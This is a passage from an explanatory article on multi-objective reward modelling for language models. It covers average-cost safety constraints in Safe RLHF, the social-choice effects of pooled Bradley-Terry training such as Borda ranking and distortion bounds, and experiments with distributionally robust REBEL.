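The limit applies only to the average. Four answers with costs of −1, −1, −1 and 2 average −0.25, which satisfies a limit of zero although one answer is unsafe. Dai and colleagues began with a limit on every answer but relaxed it because reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee that every answer meets it. Later methods try to tighten the limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes two successors, HC-RLHF, which requires the policy to meet the limit with high confidence, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and applies the trade-off while the model generates text. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the adjustable $\lambda$ with a fixed penalty that applies only when a batch's average cost exceeds the threshold.

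Nvidia's condition for its length bonus would act on each answer. If helpfulness counted only when safety reached 0.5, the dangerous recipe would score 0.005 and lose easily. Llama 2's handwritten switch between two reward models worked similarly. Nvidia tested its condition on mathematics and programming, so its value for safety is still unknown.

### A trade-off that nobody chose

A gate fitted to pooled comparisons can learn weights that no rater holds. Suppose answer A scores 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and answer B scores 0.5 and 0.9. Half of the raters care only about helpfulness and choose A, and the other half care only about safety and choose B. The gate can predict this even split by putting a weight of two thirds on helpfulness and one third on safety, which gives both answers the same total. If B scored 0.6 for safety instead, the raters would make the same choices,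 but the weight on helpfulness would be one half, because it depends on the gaps between the answers' scores as well as on what the raters want.

Bradley-Terry training on pooled choices ranks options by their Borda count, which can also overrule a majority. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example with five people choosing a colour. Two prefer red to green and green to blue. Three prefer blue to red and red to green. Counting every pairwise win gives red 7, blue 6 and green 2, so the reward favours red although three of the five like blue best.

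*AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (2026) explains that training matches the Borda ranking exactly only with unlimited comparisons and a reward model that can represent any scores. ArmoRM's gate can only blend 19 existing heads, so its ranking may depart from the Borda ranking, though not in a direction the developer chose. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists the failures to expect from averaging preferences this way, including dissatisfied majorities, minority preferences that disappear, and raters who label strategically to shift the result.

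*Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) puts a limit on how bad the result can be. The best answer's average value to people is at most

$$\left(\frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{1+e^{-\beta}}{1-e^{-\beta}}\right)^{2}$$

times that of the Borda winner, where $\beta$ measures how sharply people's choices follow what they value. The bound is 1.17 at $\beta=1$ and 6.4 at $\beta=5$. Oddly, more consistent raters allow a larger loss. If choices are noisy, a lopsided vote suggests that people care a lot, whereas a perfectly consistent rater votes the same way whether the difference is large or tiny.

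One proposed remedy is to reweight the Bradley-Terry loss. According to *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026), Hollender and Kraiczy have shown that a suitable reweighting can guarantee Pareto optimality and agreement with consistent majorities. In the colour example, this would put blue first. But a majority rule can do worse than Borda for a minority with strong needs. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) instead proposes representing groups in proportion to their size, since a policy that always gives one answer can't reflect a divided population.

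Attribute heads also make it possible to keep the same scores for everyone and vary the weights between groups. Xiong and Singh give each group its own weights and its own exponent $p$, then look for a policy that meets every group's minimum requirements, or comes as close as possible. This makes the disagreement between groups explicit, but it requires knowing which group each comparison came from.

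### Training for unknown weights

A developer may also not know which weights future users will want. If the weights can be any non-negative numbers that add up to one, an answer's lowest possible total is its lowest attribute score, so preparing for the worst case means maximising that lowest score. Knowing something about the weights makes the worst case less extreme. If the weight on helpfulness will be between 0.4 and 0.7, the original answers A and B will total at least 0.50 and 0.62 respectively, so B is the cautious choice.

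Sahu and Wells (2026), in *Online Distributionally Robust LLM Alignment via Regression to Relative Reward*, prepare for changes in the data instead. They start from REBEL, an algorithm in which the policy writes two answers and training adjusts their relative probabilities to match the difference in reward. Their robust versions minimise the worst loss over all datasets close to the real one. One version weights each example in proportion to $e^{\text{loss}/\tau}$. At $\tau=1$, two examples with losses of 1 and 2 get 27% and 73% of the weight, so training concentrates on the examples the policy fits badly.

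Sahu and Wells tested this with ArmoRM's heads. They trained a 1-billion-parameter Llama model on a fixed blend of two attribute scores, apparently helpfulness and correctness, then measured those two and three others: honesty, coherence and one labelled "ArmoRM". The robust versions did better than ordinary REBEL on the three scores outside the blend, but the paper shows this only in a chart, without giving the numbers. The test is also fairly easy, because honesty and coherence probably rise with helpfulness and correctness. A harder test would measure safety or brevity after leaving it out of the blend.

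In another experiment, they trained on ArmoRM's final score and tested on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons. They counted how often training had raised the probability of the chosen answer relative to the rejected one. For an 8-billion-parameter model, this happened in 75.0% of comparisons with ordinary REBEL and 78.0% with the best robust version. The gain is modest, and the test used existing answers rather than ones the policy wrote.

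The method also doesn't search over attribute weights. Reweighting examples can prepare a policy for different prompts or answers, but every example keeps the reward difference that the original blend of attributes gave it. If a new user reverses the blend, many of those differences change sign, and reweighting the old examples can't produce the new differences.
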